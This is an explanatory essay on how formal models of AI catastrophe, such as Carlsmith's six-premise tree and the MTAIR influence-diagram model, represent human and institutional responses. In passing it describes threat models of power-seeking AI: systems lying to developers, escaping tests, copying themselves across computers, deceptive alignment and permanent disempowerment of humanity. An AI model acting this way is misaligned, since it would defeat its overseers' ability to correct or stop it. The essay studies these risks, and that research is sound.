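# Human and institutional decisions in formal models of AI risk

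## What is a decision node, and how does it differ from a probability?

Formal models of AI risk estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe, such as the deaths of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control. A common method is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps. For example, a developer builds a capable system, the system turns out to be misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend), the developer releases it, and it does harm that nobody stops. Some steps concern the technology, and others concern what people do. After a worrying test result, people might withhold the system, shut it down, regulate it or carry on. The final estimate can depend as much on their response as on the technology.

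A modeller can represent the response in three ways. The simplest is a fixed probability, one number that nothing else in the model can change, such as a 30% chance that the developer holds back a misaligned system. A conditional response node makes the probability depend on inputs such as evidence and competitive pressure. For a decision node, the modeller describes an agent with information and goals and works out what that agent would do, instead of assigning a probability directly. All three come from diagrams that engineers, statisticians and decision analysts drew long before anyone applied them to AI.

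### Probability trees and fault trees

A probability tree starts from a single root and branches at each uncertain event, and each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) calls a path from the root to a leaf a realisation. The probability of a realisation is the product of the transition probabilities along it, and the probability of an event such as "catastrophe" is the sum of the probabilities of the realisations in which it happens. Much of the appeal of probability trees is that they need only this simple arithmetic.

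Safety engineers use two related methods, event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and follows the successes and failures of safety systems and operators forward in time. A fault tree starts at the top with the outcome the analyst fears and works backward through the combinations of failures that would produce it. Logic gates join these failures. An AND gate requires every event beneath it, while an OR gate requires at least one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for AI. Its top event is a catastrophe from an AI far more intelligent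 than humans, and an AND gate beneath it requires both that the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity and that its actions are unsafe.

Analysts have to augment a fault tree to capture failures that share a cause, as Shachter notes in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*. Shachter gives the example of a security system whose intrusion sensor and motion sensor share a power supply. Suppose each sensor is out one day in a hundred. If the failures were independent, both would be out one day in ten thousand. If the power supply causes most of the failures, the true figure is much nearer one in a hundred. Human responses can fail together in the same way, because the commercial pressure that leads a company to shorten its testing may also lead it to ignore the result.

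### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network the modeller draws the shared cause as a variable in its own right. Arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and they may not form a loop. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and each node has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of the world:

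P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. This product is the network's factorisation. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, illustrate it with a garden. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The factorisation is

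P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the rest, a table of every combination would need 63 independent numbers. The factorised version needs 17.

The saving comes from the missing arrows, and each missing arrow is a factual assumption. For example, Shachter recalls that for years the accepted model of contract bidding, from 1956, wrongly implied that a bidder who knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's value from competitors' bids. Oil companies lost many millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico before three analysts found the mistake in 1971. A company that wins an auction has learned that the other bidders thought the lease was worth less, so it has reason to suspect that its own estimate may be too high.

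Many problems can be modeled as either a tree or a network. Genewein and colleagues write that the network is more compact in these cases, but that only a tree can represent a dependence that changes direction from branch to branch. For AI risk, Jackson and colleagues value networks because the later stages of a scenario such as a cyberattack often depend on the success of earlier ones, and because analysts can update the probabilities as evidence arrives. They also warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts.

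Every variable in a Bayesian network is a chance node, which means its value is uncertain and a table of probabilities describes it. If a modeller includes a safety committee's decision, the network represents it the same way it would represent the weather.

### Observing a variable and intervening on it

Suppose a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is on. The season is then probably a dry one and it probably has not rained, because people tend to water gardens in dry weather. Now suppose the passer-by turns the sprinkler on. The pavement gets just as wet, but the act is no evidence at all about the season. Galles and Pearl write the act as do(sprinkler = on), and compute its effects by deleting one factor from the product, the table for the sprinkler given the season, and fixing the sprinkler at "on" wherever else it appears:

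P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet).

The same distinction holds in a tree. Genewein and colleagues explain that an analyst accounts for an observation by removing every path on which the observed event does not happen and rescaling the rest, which changes probabilities both upstream and downstream of the event. To represent an intervention, the analyst changes only the branches at the point where the event comes about and leaves everything upstream unchanged.

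Interventions only make sense if the arrows run from causes to effects. In Shachter's example of a car's fuel gauge, a network with an arrow from the tank to the gauge and a network with the arrow reversed can fit the same observations equally well. Only the first correctly predicts that pushing the needle to "full" by hand puts no petrol in the tank.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an intervention as replacing a variable's probability table with a different one, which need not force the variable to a single value. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that jams and from then on always reads "no wind". A law that raised the chance of withholding a dangerous model from 30% to 60% would also be an intervention under this definition.

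### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node, one for decisions and one for what the decision-maker values. According to Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute first used such diagrams in 1973, in a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency on political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. The agency wanted to know whether to put more resources into intelligence there, so the analysts tried to measure the value of the information it produced, meaning how much better a decision-maker could expect to do by having it before choosing. There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, and the analysts at first used the diagrams to build smaller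 trees from fewer probability assessments.

The field credits the invention of influence diagrams to a paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, though a colleague named Miller devised the graphical convention and Howard coined the name. *Influence Diagrams*, reprinted as Howard and Matheson (2005), presents the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and people without technical training can follow.

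Chance nodes, usually drawn as ovals, work as they do in a Bayesian network. Decision nodes are rectangles, each with a list of the actions open to the agent. Utility nodes, often diamonds, record how much the agent values each outcome, and if there are several, the agent's total utility is usually their sum. The meaning of an arrow depends on the node it enters. Bielza and colleagues distinguish conditional arrows into chance nodes, which show probabilistic dependence, functional arrows into utility nodes, which show what the agent cares about, and informational arrows into decision nodes, which show what the agent knows when choosing.

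Informational arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision. They are easy to misread as showing everything the decision depends on, but Shachter points out that a good decision depends on everything in the diagram. Suppose a traveller has to put down a deposit on a holiday. The weather affects how the holiday turns out, so an arrow runs from the weather to the traveller's satisfaction. No arrow runs from the weather to the booking, because nobody knows the weather when the deposit is due. The traveller does have a forecast, so an arrow runs from the forecast to the booking. When there are several decisions in sequence, a "no forgetting" rule also applies, which means that at each decision the agent still knows all its earlier choices and everything it had observed before them. This is a generous assumption about an individual, and even more so about an organisation that can lose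 knowledge when staff leave.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each thing it may have observed. *Flexible Policy Construction by Information Refinement* (2013) uses the example of someone who hears a weather report on the radio, looks out of the window and either takes an umbrella or leaves it. A policy for this person covers every combination of report and view, including the combinations that never come up. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility:

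π* = the policy π that maximises E_π[U]

where U is the agent's total utility and E_π is its average over everything that might happen if the agent follows π. The definition ignores the labour of finding the policy. An agent for whom calculation is expensive may do better overall with a rule that falls short of optimal in this sense.

Friedl and colleagues give a formal definition that shows how a decision differs from a probability. In their version of the influence diagram, called a causal influence diagram, the modeller supplies a probability table for every variable except the decisions. A decision node is a node whose table is empty. The diagram gives no probability for anything downstream of the decision until a policy fills in the table, which turns the diagram into an ordinary Bayesian network.

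### What makes a variable a decision

Once a policy is in place, a decision node has a probability table like any other node, and nobody could tell from the numbers alone that an agent chose them. The difference appears when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

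Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that heads left gets it 30% of the time. An observer who watched the mouse only in this setup might write "goes right" into a table as a fixed fact about it. But if the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has had the chance to learn this, the mouse goes left. The table for the mouse's choice changes because the table for the cheese changed. With an ordinary chance node, the modeller would have to change the mouse's table by hand.

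Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles its policy, which the agent knows about and can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards, when the agent keeps following a rule that may no longer suit its situation. By their definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching a heater exactly as before even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that designed it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, when a company's staff apply a written release rule to the letter, we could compare them to the thermostat and place the decision with the committee that wrote the rule and could rewrite it.

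Whether a node is a decision also depends on whose problem the diagram describes. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the treatment is a decision node when the patient draws the diagram, but a chance node when the clinic offering the test draws it, because the clinic does not control the patient's choice. How far modellers should go in assigning probabilities to other people's choices is disputed.

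### An invented example

The three encodings are easiest to compare on a single case. This one is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

A developer has trained a new AI model that is misaligned with probability 20%. Before release, the developer runs a test that flags 60% of misaligned models and 10% of safe ones. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe with probability 10% if the developer releases it. Safe models and withheld models never cause one. If the developer released the model whatever the test result, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

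Suppose there are 1,000 such models. Of these, 200 are misaligned, and the test flags 120 of them. The other 800 are safe, and the test flags 80. Of the 200 flagged models, 120 (60%) are therefore misaligned, and releasing a flagged model carries a 6% chance of catastrophe. Of the 800 unflagged models, 80 (10%) are misaligned, and releasing an unflagged model carries a 1% chance.

Response A is a fixed probability. The modeller assumes that the developer withholds a misaligned model 30% of the time, without explaining why. The risk is the probability of one path through a probability tree: the model is misaligned (0.2), the developer releases it anyway (0.7), and catastrophe follows (0.1). This gives 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.4%. The calculation doesn't include the test. The test may be the reason for the 30%, but the risk model doesn't link the two.

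Response B is a conditional response node with two parents, the test result and competitive pressure. Pressure is high half the time, regardless of the model. The developer withholds a flagged model 80% of the time when pressure is low and 20% of the time when it is high, and never withholds an unflagged one. On average, the developer withholds half of all flagged models. Since the test flags 60% of misaligned models, the developer withholds 30% of the misaligned ones, and the risk is again 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.4%. This is the average of a 1.04% risk when pressure is low and a 1.76% risk when it is high.

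A and B thus give the same answer. Someone who read only the headline figure of 1.4% could not tell whether the modeller had guessed one number for the human response or built it from a test and a market.

Response B also shows the difference between observing and intervening on a human decision. Suppose an outsider learns that the developer has withheld a model. The developer withholds only flagged models, so the chance that this one is misaligned is 60%. If a regulator had instead ordered the developer to withhold the model without looking at the test, the chance would still be 20%. Out of a thousand models, the developer in B releases 900, of which 140 are misaligned, so a model the outsider sees released carries a risk of about 1.6%. If someone had compelled the release regardless of the test result, the risk would be 2%.

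Response C is a decision node. Its only informational arrow comes from the test result, so the developer never sees directly whether the model is misaligned. In the utility node, the developer gains a benefit from any release and suffers a loss if a catastrophe follows. Withholding is worth zero. Releasing is worthwhile when the ratio of benefit to loss exceeds the chance of catastrophe, which is 6% after a flag and 1% without one. The loss counted here is the developer's own, which could be much smaller than the harm to everybody else.

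With two possible test results and two actions, there are four policies. The table shows the risk under each policy and the developer's expected utility, as a fraction of the loss, for two values of the benefit-to-loss ratio.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Expected utility, ratio 0.03 | Expected utility, ratio 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 2.0% | 0.010 | **0.060** |
| Release only if unflagged | 0.8% | **0.016** | 0.056 |
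| Release only if flagged | 1.2% | −0.006 | 0.004 |
| Never release | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At a ratio of 0.03, the optimal policy is to release unflagged models and withhold flagged ones. The remaining risk comes from misaligned models that the test misses, and is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8%. At a ratio of 0.08, the optimal policy is to release every model, and the risk is 2%, the same as without the test. Developers at both ratios draw the same conclusion from a test result about how dangerous the model is, but the developer at 0.08 has more to gain from release relative to what it stands to lose.

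The two figures average 1.4%, so an analyst who could not tell which ratio described the developer, and thought the two equally likely, would report the same headline risk as A and B. The three models would give different results only once something in the example changed.

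## How do probability trees for AI catastrophe encode what people do?

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a probability tree for AI catastrophe that more than thirty people have since filled in with their own numbers. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in unintended ways and humanity permanently loses control to them by 2070. These systems make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

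The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
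| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

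### Where the human choices are

At least four of the six premises depend on how people respond to a dangerous system, though none is about that response. Premise 2 uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, Carlsmith counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables. The 80% therefore describes how strong the incentives are, and the tree has no separate branch for whether developers act on them.

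Premise 3 concerns institutions as well as engineering, because the attractiveness of an unsafe system depends partly on what would happen to a company that deployed it. Carlsmith expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make decision-makers warier of systems they are unsure about, and this is one of his reasons for putting the premise's probability no higher than 40%.

Premise 4 is about deployed systems, so it includes the decision to release them. It also includes the response to earlier, smaller failures. Carlsmith expects a good number of these "warning shots", such as a fairly weak system that lies to its developers or tries to break out of a test environment. Trillion-dollar damage would require that people had not responded to them adequately, which is part of why he gives the premise a 35% chance of being false. But he is pessimistic about international coordination,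 and he expects less responsible actors to deploy risky systems first and put pressure on the rest to follow.

Premise 5 depends most heavily on what people do. By that point, AI systems have already done about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, and the question is whether anyone can stop them. Carlsmith explains the 40% he assigns to it in only a few sentences, writing that things would look dire but the world might still get its act together.

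His reasons are in an earlier chapter on what he calls correction, which means noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. Correction may be easy, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. A frightening failure might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and Carlsmith points out that accidents did reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the US. But he gives several reasons not to rely on this:

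- Developers may fix the behaviour they saw and leave its cause in place. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect.
- More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so warning shots may become rarer even if the systems are no safer.
- Some actors will go ahead anyway, because they think the risk is lower or are willing to accept more of it.

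Carlsmith also expects correction to be harder if AI capabilities advance very quickly, or if safe systems cost much more than risky ones.

The chapter thus describes something close to a conditional response node, where the chance of an adequate response depends on how early the warnings come, how fast AI advances and how strong the competition is. The tree, though, reduces this to a fixed probability. To estimate how a licensing law would change the 5%, a reader would have to guess new values for premises 3, 4 and 5 separately, and nothing in the tree would keep the three guesses consistent.

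### What reviewers and forecasters said

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of the reviews and each reviewer's probabilities. The table shows ten reviewers' probabilities for premises 4 and 5, next to Carlsmith's own. The last column multiplies the two to give the chance that humanity loses control if the first three premises are true.

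| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
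| Eli Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |

The reviewers' probabilities for premise 5 range from 0.5% to 95%, but they don't rank how much each reviewer trusts human institutions, because that trust can lower the probability of premise 4 instead. The anonymous engineer gives one of the highest figures for premise 5 but is among the most optimistic about people, and gives premise 4 only 10% because he or she expects warning shots and the reaction to them to prevent large failures. Aschenbrenner thinks large failures are likely but fairly easy to correct, so his optimism lowers his figure for premise 5. Multiplying the two premises gives similar results for both reviewers, 9% for the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner.

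The reviewers' reasons also combine claims about people with claims about technology. Aschenbrenner is optimistic partly because of control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems, except if there is a very sudden jump in capability. Kokotajlo doubts that suitable warning shots will come and that civilisation would respond adequately if they did. Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate variable, which would have separated some of these views. The reviewers also disagree widely about other premises (their estimates for premise 1 range from 10% to over 99%), so their disagreement about premise 5 doesn't prove that human behaviour is harder to predict than technology. But a single number for premise 5 leaves the source of that disagreement unclear.

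The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. They first worked alone, then compared views as a group. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports that their final medians for the six premises were, in order, 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that unsafe but attractive systems become possible and that the incentives to build them are strong, while his numbers imply 21%. For premises 4 and 5 together, their medians imply about 1%, compared with his 26%. Nearly all of their optimism about avoiding a loss of control therefore comes from these two premises, which contain most of the human response. We can't tell from the medians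 alone whether they were counting on people to respond well or on AI systems to be too weak to take over. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat, in part because the forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much.

### The multiple-stage objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low and partly blamed the method. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage a middling probability, an error critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. If every stage gets about one half, a tree with n stages gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's appendix includes both a six-premise and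 a three-premise version of the argument, and both give about 5%, which is between those two figures.

A related mistake is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Premise 5 assumes that four things have already gone wrong, and their causes may still be present. This matters especially for human responses, because the institutions that would have to prevent disempowerment in premise 5 are largely the ones that failed to prevent the damage in premise 4.

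An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the world's institutions are equally likely to be good or bad at handling AI failures. If they are good, trillion-dollar damage has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of growing into disempowerment. If they are bad, the chances are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's numbers for premises 4 and 5. But trillion-dollar damage is more likely when institutions are bad, so once it has happened, the probability that they are bad rises from 50% to 69%. The correct figure for premise 5 is then 52%, which raises the total for the tree from 5.1% to 6.6%.

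The correction is worthwhile but small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. Soares's rough numbers were 77% for the three-premise version and 69% for the six-premise version. Even if Carlsmith's six figures were all averages of this kind, and one hidden factor linked the premises as tightly as the averages allow, the total could not exceed 40%, the lowest of the six. Most of the gap must come from different views about AI and about people. Soares accepts that they disagree substantively in this way, and much of the disagreement concerns the human response.

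He expects governments and companies to waste any warning shot. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, which he describes as a $10 trillion warning about biological risks. It did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. He argues that only a handful of academics defend that research, while enormous business interests would defend AI. He also thinks few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so there may be no large warning.

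Carlsmith found the virus research example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had produced strong reactions. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought it unlikely. Carlsmith also said he was considering changing premise 5 to link trillion-dollar damage more closely with full disempowerment.

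Carlsmith defends multiplying probabilities across stages because some claims do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He argues that forecasting the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide how much has to go wrong. If one underlying factor links several stages, he prefers to make it an explicit premise, and he names "general civilizational incompetence" as a candidate. In a Bayesian network, the modeller would draw such a factor as a shared parent of those stages.

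The superforecasters' answers give some support to Soares. Multiplying their six medians gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the difference may arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

Soares also points out that dividing catastrophe into more stages tends to lower the estimated risk, while dividing survival into more stages tends to raise it. In his example, survival requires enough time (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. Dividing the human response in premise 5 into stages can introduce the same bias. Suppose a successful response requires people to notice the danger, agree on what it means, act, and choose an action that works. If each step has an invented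 probability of 70%, the response succeeds 24% of the time, whereas Carlsmith's single number implies that disempowerment fails to follow 60% of the time.

### Restraint as a separate factor

In his later work Carlsmith does separate the human response from the technical problem, though not in the tree. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, distinguishes a "problem profile" from a "competence profile". The problem profile is everything about the difficulty of making AI safe that people cannot change, such as how readily standard training produces systems that scheme against their developers. The competence profile is how well civilisation responds. The overall risk combines the two:

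P(failure) = Σ P(problem profile) × P(failure | problem profile)

where the sum runs over all the problems humanity might turn out to face, and competence determines the last term.

Carlsmith divides competence into three main parts. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when necessary. Each developer has its own level of each, and one careless developer can endanger everybody.

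His formal argument did not change in the same way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a version that Carlsmith published in 2025, with the same six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Carlsmith therefore treats restraint by developers and governments as a separate factor in his strategic writing but still includes it within the other premises in his probability tree.

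Carlsmith had joined the AI company Anthropic by the time of his later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which treats restraint as a choice with payoffs. He separates what one actor can do alone, such as using a lead over competitors to spend more time on safety, from what several actors must do together. He is more hopeful about a government regulating companies within its own borders than about agreements between states.

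Carlsmith's example has two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. If your country gets there first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. If the rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, since you would lower the risk and gain more influence over the world afterward. If the rival is going to hold back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, which could easily outweigh anything you gained. Each country does best by matching the other's choice, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Carlsmith adds that real governments may be wrong about the risk and might then rush regardless.

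A fixed probability leaves out this structure. If each country knows what the other will do, the chance that a country holds back is close to 0% in one outcome and close to 100% in the other, and the countries' decisions are almost perfectly correlated. A modeller who thought the two outcomes equally likely might just write down a 50% chance that a country holds back.

### Risk with and without a special response

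For any estimate that includes a human response, we can ask what the risk would be without it. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. He explained the AI figure as a two-stage tree in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and, if it does, a 20% chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future.

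The 20% is a forecast of what will actually happen, so it has to allow for whatever people do to prevent the loss of control. A baseline estimate would assume that nobody makes a special effort. The two are related by

forecast = (1 − q) × risk without a special response + q × risk with one

where q is the probability that the special response happens. Many different beliefs fit the same forecast. Suppose q is one half. If the risk after creation is 30% without a special response and 10% with one, the forecast is 20%. If the risks are 22% and 18%, the forecast is also 20%. Including the 50% chance of creation, both sets of beliefs give Ord's 1 in 10. But making the response certain would cut the total risk to 5% under the first set of beliefs and only to 9% under the second.

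The stated uncertainty is too wide to tell these apart. A caption in *The Precipice*, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of roughly 3% to 30%, which covers every total in the example.

A reader who lowers the 1 in 10 because "people will surely do something" mistakes a forecast for a baseline and counts the response twice. The opposite mistake, treating a baseline as a forecast, leaves the response out. Carlsmith's 5% is also a forecast, since he already allowed for warning shots, regulation and companies' interest in avoiding disasters in his numbers for premises 4 and 5.

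### A tree from 2026

A more recent tree sorts catastrophes mainly by what the AI systems are like. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that organises small research projects, mapped the assumptions behind the "doom debate", the argument over whether AI will destroy humanity. The branches at each level do not overlap, and their probabilities add up to 100%. The tree asks up to four questions:

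1. Does AI make an existential catastrophe more likely?
2. If so, does the danger come from several AI systems or from a single dominant one?
3. If there is a single dominant system, does it have an internal model of what would cause such a catastrophe?
4. If it has one, does it expect its own actions to change the risk?

This gives five end points, each with a probability of arising and a probability that catastrophe follows.

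The tree has no question about whether a developer releases a system, a government regulates it or anyone shuts it down. Human action appears only in the examples of what belongs on each branch. The examples for several AI systems include paranoia between nations that each have powerful AI. Those for a single dominant system include a system that gives dangerous weapons to a rogue state and a freeze on AI development that comes too late. A well-timed freeze could change how likely and how dangerous several of the end points are, and a user of the tree would have to work out each change by hand.

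## How does the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project encode human responses?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to put most of the arguments about AI catastrophe into a single model. It began with a 2019 diagram by the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, which mapped the main disagreements in the field and how they depend on one another. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led a team that enlarged this map and began publishing the result in 2021. They wanted a working model in which users could change one belief and see how the risk changed. Their summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a first software version that can accept probability estimates.

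The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams and calculating with them. Most nodes are either variables, which stand for hypotheses or quantities, or modules, which contain smaller diagrams. The central event is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do. The inputs are mostly about technology, such as progress in hardware and neuroscience. They feed into modules on how developers might build HLMI, how suddenly AI would then improve, and whether safety research would succeed.

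The model has two main outputs. One is a catastrophe in which a single AI project or a coalition gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. The other is a loss of control in which AI systems gain influence gradually and in many places, without anyone gaining such an advantage. Both are points of no return, after which the team considers an existential catastrophe very likely, so a human response can only matter in this model if it comes earlier.

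Much of the risk passes through one node, misaligned HLMI, which has three conditions:

misaligned HLMI = (someone builds HLMI) AND (nobody has aligned it ahead of time) AND (people cannot correct course as they go)

### Funding and the research race

The Investment node at the top of the overview diagram represents the decision about what kind of research to fund, according to Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study on the software company's website. This is the clearest choice in the model, and it belongs to the model's intended users, who want to know which work would reduce the risk most. These users are trying to predict what governments and AI companies will do, so those actions are part of the uncertain world, just as a patient's treatment was a chance node for the clinic in Shachter's screening example. In Analytica's description, the funder aims to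 prevent catastrophe, but the description doesn't specify what the funder knows when choosing or what each option costs, both of which a full decision problem would need.

Investment affects how soon safety research succeeds. The team modeled this in most detail for iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal in which people with AI assistants supervise the training of a more capable assistant and then repeat the process. The model estimates the year this research will be good enough, which depends on investment and luck, and compares it with the year HLMI arrives.

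A node called Extra time can help safety research win this race. It covers the possibility that people recognise a "fire alarm" for HLMI and that safety research then speeds up because of new insights or more resources. This is the model's nearest equivalent to the warning shots in Carlsmith's report. However, the alarm only speeds up research and doesn't lead developers to slow down or governments to step in, even though delaying HLMI by five years would have the same effect on the race as finishing the research five years sooner.

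Another human choice is implicit in the technical conditions. For the research to count as successful, the safe method must also be competitive, meaning affordable to train, competitive to run, and able to reach any level of capability. This requirement makes sense if developers will never give up any competitiveness for safety. But a law or an agreement between companies might make them do so, and then a less competitive method could be enough.

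### Correcting course

The third condition for misaligned HLMI is the part of the model that comes closest to representing what people do when an AI system looks misaligned. The module "Correct course as we go" includes two ways to avoid disaster after HLMI arrives. People may catch and fix dangerous behaviour themselves, or AI systems may advance safety research faster than capabilities.

Whether people can fix the behaviour depends first on whether the system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. If it is, the team expects people to be able to deal with problems as they arise. If it isn't, success depends on two more things:

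- **How visible the misbehaviour is.** People are less likely to notice a problem if the system seeks influence over them, or if it is deceptively aligned, which means it behaves well during training so that its developers will deploy it.
- **How fast AI is advancing.** Faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct a problem before the system becomes more capable.

This is a conditional response node, and it is more informative than a single number for "people fail to stop it". A user can see, for example, why better tools for detecting deception would reduce the risk. But all of these inputs are technical. If two companies built equally corrigible systems at the same speed, the module would give them the same chance of correcting course, even if one had a safety team that could stop a release and the other ignored its test results.

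The module in effect combines noticing a problem with acting on it, which can matter a lot. In a hypothetical case where people notice dangerous behaviour 80% of the time and always act on it, they correct course 80% of the time. If they act on only 60% of the problems they notice, they correct course 48% of the time with the same technology.

### Governments, companies and society

Institutions have a more visible role in the part of the model about decisive strategic advantage. A leading AI project can gain this advantage only if "governing systems" fail to prevent it. The team groups state governments, institutions, laws and norms in this single node, along with other AI systems and rival HLMI projects. The team lists what belongs in the node but doesn't explain what would make these systems succeed or fail, such as how early a government learns about the project or whether it has the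 legal power to intervene.

The team describes the economic side of the same question in much more detail. It assumes that a project has taken over once it produces more than half of the world's GDP. The model calculates how long this would take and compares that time with the project's lead over its competitors. For example, a project that starts with 1% of world output and doubles every year relative to everyone else needs between six and seven years to pass 50%, so a two-year lead would not be enough. A government could tax the project, break it up or take it over in that time, but the model covers all responses like these with the governing systems node.

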